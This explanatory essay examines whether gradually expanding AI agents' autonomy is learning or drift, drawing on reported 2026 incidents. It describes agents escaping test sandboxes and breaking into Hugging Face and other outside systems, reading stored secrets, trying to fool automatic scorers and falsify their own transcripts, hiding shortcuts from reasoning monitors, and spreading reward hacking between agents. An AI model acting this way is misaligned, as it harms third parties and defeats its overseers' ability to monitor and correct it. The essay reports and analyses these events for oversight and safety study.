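Many AI developers and governments favor earned autonomy, in which people check an agent closely at first and relax approval requirements as it proves reliable. Most employers treat new staff the same way. This approach is also hard to avoid, because nobody can approve every step of a long task.

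From the outside, the policy can look just like normalization of deviance. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI in a December 2025 essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Rehberger argues that companies have come to treat the output of language models as reliable, although it is partly random and attackers can sometimes influence it. Some of the growing trust is justified because models have improved, but a year without an attack shows little about how an agent would behave under attack.

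Learning differs from drift in what people count as evidence of reliability. The number of actions that users have approved is the most convenient evidence, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Suppose the office manager has approved 1,000 of the agent's payments without refusing any as improper. If she would have caught every improper one, the rule of three puts their true share below about 0.3%. If she catches fewer, we have to divide by the share that she catches:

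| Share of improper payments she would catch | Upper bound after 1,000 approvals |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 13.6% (the average in Anthropic's experiment) | 2.2% |
| 5% (late in a session) | 6% |
| 0% (automatic approval) | None |

An accountant who carefully checked 136 payments chosen at random and found nothing wrong would reach the same 2.2% as the manager with her 1,000 approvals. To measure the manager's catch rate, the company can plant improper payments among the real ones, much as airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. (All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking.)

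Approvals can also turn into precedents. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and auto mode let 17% through. In most of the misses the researchers examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. Staff in the office make much the same mistake when they cite the permission from week 41 to justify the next exception.

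For earned autonomy to count as learning, the company should decide beforehand what evidence would justify granting the agent its next permission and what evidence would justify revoking it. The criteria for revoking are easy to forget. If the company grants new permissions after good months but only explains the bad ones, the agent's autonomy can only grow.

The standard for oversight can also change. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams. This was a policy change rather than oversight drift, because the company chose it deliberately and published its reasons. Its test was whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a reasonable way to choose between the two today, and 89% is far better than 13.6%. As a permanent standard, however, it would weaken as users became less attentive, because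 an automated reviewer could catch less and still pass.

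## What AI developers' tests and incident records have caught and missed

AI developers test their models before release and keep transcripts of what the models do, often including the reasoning the models write as they work. Few auditors have had such a detailed record. In 2026, developers discovered from some of these transcripts that models had broken into real companies days or months earlier.

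In a cybersecurity test, a developer asks a model to break into a practice target to measure how dangerous its skills are. The developer removes some of the usual safeguards and relies on a sealed environment to contain the model. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of such an environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Claude models also broke into outside systems during tests like these, in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In those incidents, a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet.

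| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | A live alert about other activity, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Three incidents with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | April at the earliest | July 24 | A review of 141,006 old test runs |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | A second review, after the first had missed it |

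The dates come from a technical report OpenAI published in August, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a longer assessment Anthropic published in September.

Outsiders contributed much to both companies' discoveries, although Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Three days later, while investigating a different alert, OpenAI found some stolen Hugging Face credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

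OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. It started on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. The evidence was easy to find once somebody looked, but the transcripts from January had been in its records for about seven months. None of the victims had reported anything either, and the two organizations Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed anything.

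Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the first three incidents, which appeared in only six of the 141,006 runs. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of those six.

These incidents happened quickly. Each of the Claude runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. At Hugging Face, the agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions within a few days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The incidents are therefore better evidence of the value of records than of the effect of a slow pace. A review that comes seven months late can't prevent a break-in that took a day. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this point in an NCSC statement warning against relying on detection after the fact. But if an agent gains one permission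 a week for two years, a review seven months after the first permission still leaves 17 months to intervene.

### Three alarms at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face was fast, but it had a longer history. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation. In May some of them began to leave each other notes in a piece of shared software, and these notes grew into a message board. Around May 26, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using it and saw other agents reaching the internet without permission. Three live alarms followed:

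- **June 27.** A security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **July 5.** After the shared software had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the route the agents had used and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day agents reached the internet another way.
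- **July 19.** The security tool flagged unusual activity again. About five and a half hours later, responders began to stop the tests. In the meantime agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself.

The alarms worked better than the responses to them. A hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking, so in June the staff had a ready explanation for what they saw, much as workers at Davis-Besse did for the acid on the reactor lid. One team had also seen the message board in May, and the staff on call had seen it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realize that it existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

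OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. The most serious ones now reach security and research staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff now need a reason to continue, which nobody needed on June 27, when the test went on because nobody saw a reason to stop it. NASA was supposed to apply the same burden of proof before a launch, but had reversed it by the night before *Challenger* flew.

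### What the old transcripts showed

After the break-in, OpenAI searched millions of old transcripts and found trends it had missed. Agents had cheated more and more on their tasks over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, they increasingly probed systems outside their task, especially when their proper tools were missing or broken. Training sometimes rewarded this, which made it more likely to happen again.

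During one training run, the overall rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. This trend would have been easy to miss even with a chart, and an alert based on the number of incidents wouldn't have been triggered.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Like the claim that a statistical test could have caught Shipman in 1985, this is a best case, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for. The older monitoring mainly covered employees' use of coding agents rather than training and tests, so it had almost no chance of detecting this kind of behavior, however many steps the behavior took.

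The transcripts also show when agents misbehaved. Of the 898 tasks in the test OpenAI was running, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Yet unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar case in a cybersecurity test that a setup mistake had made impossible. A model tried to get into the institute's systems from the open internet, and AISI reports that a live security alert caught the attempt.

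This limits what a company can learn from a long, clean record. If the office agent has spent a year on tasks it could complete by permitted means, the record provides little evidence of what it would do with a task it couldn't complete that way.

### A record that AI helps to write and read

People can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the same difficulty with about 1,300 very long transcripts from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often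 unreliable.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They wrongly expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, so they also looked for ways to falsify those. They succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Both statements may be true if they concern different copies of the record. Still, the agents had a reason to alter the evidence about themselves, so a long record of their behavior is less trustworthy than NASA's record of burned seals.

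A complete transcript can mislead too. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Claude had written in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 incident one at a time to separate copies of the model, and they were much more likely to recognize a real system. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still usually went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

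One of Anthropic's new monitors made the same mistake. When the company ran it on the old transcripts, it raised no alarm because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. This is a good reason to use monitors that rely on different evidence, since a second monitor reading the same reasoning might well have been misled too.

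### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed misbehavior this serious, although its earlier system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) had described milder forms. Such tests can mislead partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. These figures measure different things, so we can't treat them as a single upward trend.

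The 96% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If that rate is also about 96%, the model can't tell tests from real work, and its behavior in tests may be fairly representative. If the rate is 10%, the suspicion is strong evidence of a test, and a misaligned model could use it to decide when to behave.

What a model does in a test may not match what it does elsewhere. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, but in the Claude incidents, the belief that nothing was real seems to have made some models behave worse. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognize tests more often than researchers think and may also better understand how people monitor them, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

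In May 2026 AISI's Jordan Taylor gave the personal view that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but that this might get much harder. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. If this continues, a company's later records will be longer but less informative than its early ones.

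### Google's training error

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

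Someone who looked only for admissions in the model's reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the error and more than one in three after it, while seeing a reassuring decline in admissions. Karnofsky imagined two people arguing over a chart like this, and here the pessimist would have been right to distrust it. Google could tell the decline was misleading because it compared the model's reasoning with its actions. It cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

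Anthropic has had the same problem as Google. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the company's August risk report, lists a section on reasoning that Anthropic had exposed to grading pressure.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

So far, the standards that drift have mostly been human ones, but agents can also change each other's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

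This resembles normalization of deviance only in part. If Vaid's agents had come to accept cheating because nothing bad followed, seeing a cheat rejected should have deterred most of them. It did little to reduce cheating, so the example seems to matter more than its consequences. Another difference is that NASA's staff believed the shuttle was safe, whereas METR found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognizing that it was outside their task.

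Training comes closer to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described. When training rewards an agent for breaking a rule, the agent becomes more likely to break it again, and after enough rounds the behavior becomes routine, whether or not the agent believes it is acceptable.

For drift to continue, a changed standard also has to last. Human staff remember theirs from week to week, but a new copy of a model carries nothing over from earlier sessions unless training has changed it or other agents have left notes it can read. Both conditions held for OpenAI's agents. The internal model behind most of the attack was trained while the first message board existed, and after OpenAI shut that board down, agents running on the model set up another.

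Expanding an agent's permissions slowly therefore doesn't guarantee that its behavior will change slowly. If a company gives 256 agents one new permission a week, one accepted cheat could lead many of them to use all their existing permissions differently, perhaps within hours. An overseer who judged each agent against the others could then find that cheating was typical.

### METR's doubts about a "low" risk

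Anthropic has raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk very low but not fully negligible in October 2025. Anthropic gave much the same rating in February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August report raised the rating from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

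METR examined the August rating in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

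METR's reason for agreeing matters as AI autonomy slowly expands. If models are safe because they can't yet do much harm, a year without a catastrophe is evidence about what they could do that year, but weaker evidence about what more capable models would do with the same access.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. To see how much this matters, suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods never mistake a low risk for a high one. A rating of "low" should reduce your estimate to about 2% if the methods would detect a high risk nine times out of ten, but only to about 18% if they would detect it one time in ten.

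The change from "very low" to "low" counts against the idea that Anthropic is simply getting used to risk, because the company put the deterioration in writing. But a written acknowledgment doesn't rule this out, since NASA also gave the shuttle's seals a stricter rating and then kept flying.

### Do AI companies resemble NASA and Boeing?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show four mechanisms that preceded past disasters. The 2026 incidents give some evidence on each:

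- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like a source of delay, so people who want caution have to win the argument. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after it found agents in control of its software, which fits, although it had made repairs and doesn't say that it was in a hurry. After the breach it shut down the internal model behind most of the attack and delayed the release of its next model, Astra.
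- **False assurance from past success.** Companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as proof of safety. Anthropic had seen mild recklessness in earlier models, and it says that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.
- **Structural secrecy.** OpenAI's message board is the clearest example, because several employees knew about it and the leaders who needed to know did not grasp its importance.
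- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies. But outside oversight of AI was weak to begin with, and in 2026 it grew somewhat, as OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR access to their transcripts.

METR's independence has limits. OpenAI paid it nothing for the investigation but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

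Barkett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. The evidence is consistent with normalization of deviance, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. AI failures are harder to measure than a burned shuttle seal. People in AI safety are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was, though awareness may not be enough if the incentives stay the same. The paper also treats companies and government programs as more alike than they probably are.

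They suggest studying the accounts of people who have left AI companies. One recent example is David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson resigned in October 2026 and said the companies weren't nearly careful enough. Such people know a lot, but they are a skewed sample because employees who think everything is fine have less reason to resign in public.

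### Fixed limits, older models and rivals

Safety documents are a better place to look for a moving baseline, because companies publish and date them. These documents compare models against at least three different baselines.

Some tests compare a new model with an older one. In a simulated test that Anthropic based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a big improvement but still a high rate for attacks on outsiders, and Anthropic calls it concerning. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on related tests, so almost any successor would look good by comparison.

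A company can also compare itself with its rivals. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With this kind of comparison, the accepted level of risk can rise without anyone breaking a rule. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each model is 5% riskier than the other company's latest, the risk after 20 releases is about 2.7 times as high as at the start. OpenAI's framework sets conditions meant to prevent this, including a requirement that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

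Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, the company has published regular risk reports since early 2026. These should describe the total risk from its models, even when those models add little to the risk from competitors' models, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This helps keep the baseline for judging risk from drifting. But the new version also dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, includes this change in a list of complaints cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

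Fixed limits have problems too, because it can be hard to tell whether a model has passed one. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra said it looked as if the threshold had already been crossed. With a range that wide, people can disagree for months about whether a model has passed a fixed limit. The tests meant to settle the question can also stop being useful. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability were saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

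METR, an outside reviewer, had identified part of this problem earlier in the year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could help tell learning from normalization. If companies are learning, their policy changes should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing risk, the changes should follow competitive events, and the policies should become more permissive over time.

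By that test, much of what happened in 2026 looks like learning. OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after the break-in, and it is setting limits on misbehavior during training that, if exceeded, would trigger a response. Anthropic added tests for the behavior it had missed and set new requirements for its testing partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents in one of them took action against real people. It restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had also begun to commit to sabotage reports before any of these incidents came to light, because it expected its next models to come close to one of its fixed thresholds.

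The main loosening was Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to stop even if rivals kept going. Like the switch to auto mode, this was a deliberate policy change rather than oversight drift. But it fits the competitive explanation better than the other changes do, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. The new monitoring rules take some time and money, but a company can follow them and still release models. These few changes can't settle the question, but AI companies may be learning to run safer tests while becoming less willing to stop.
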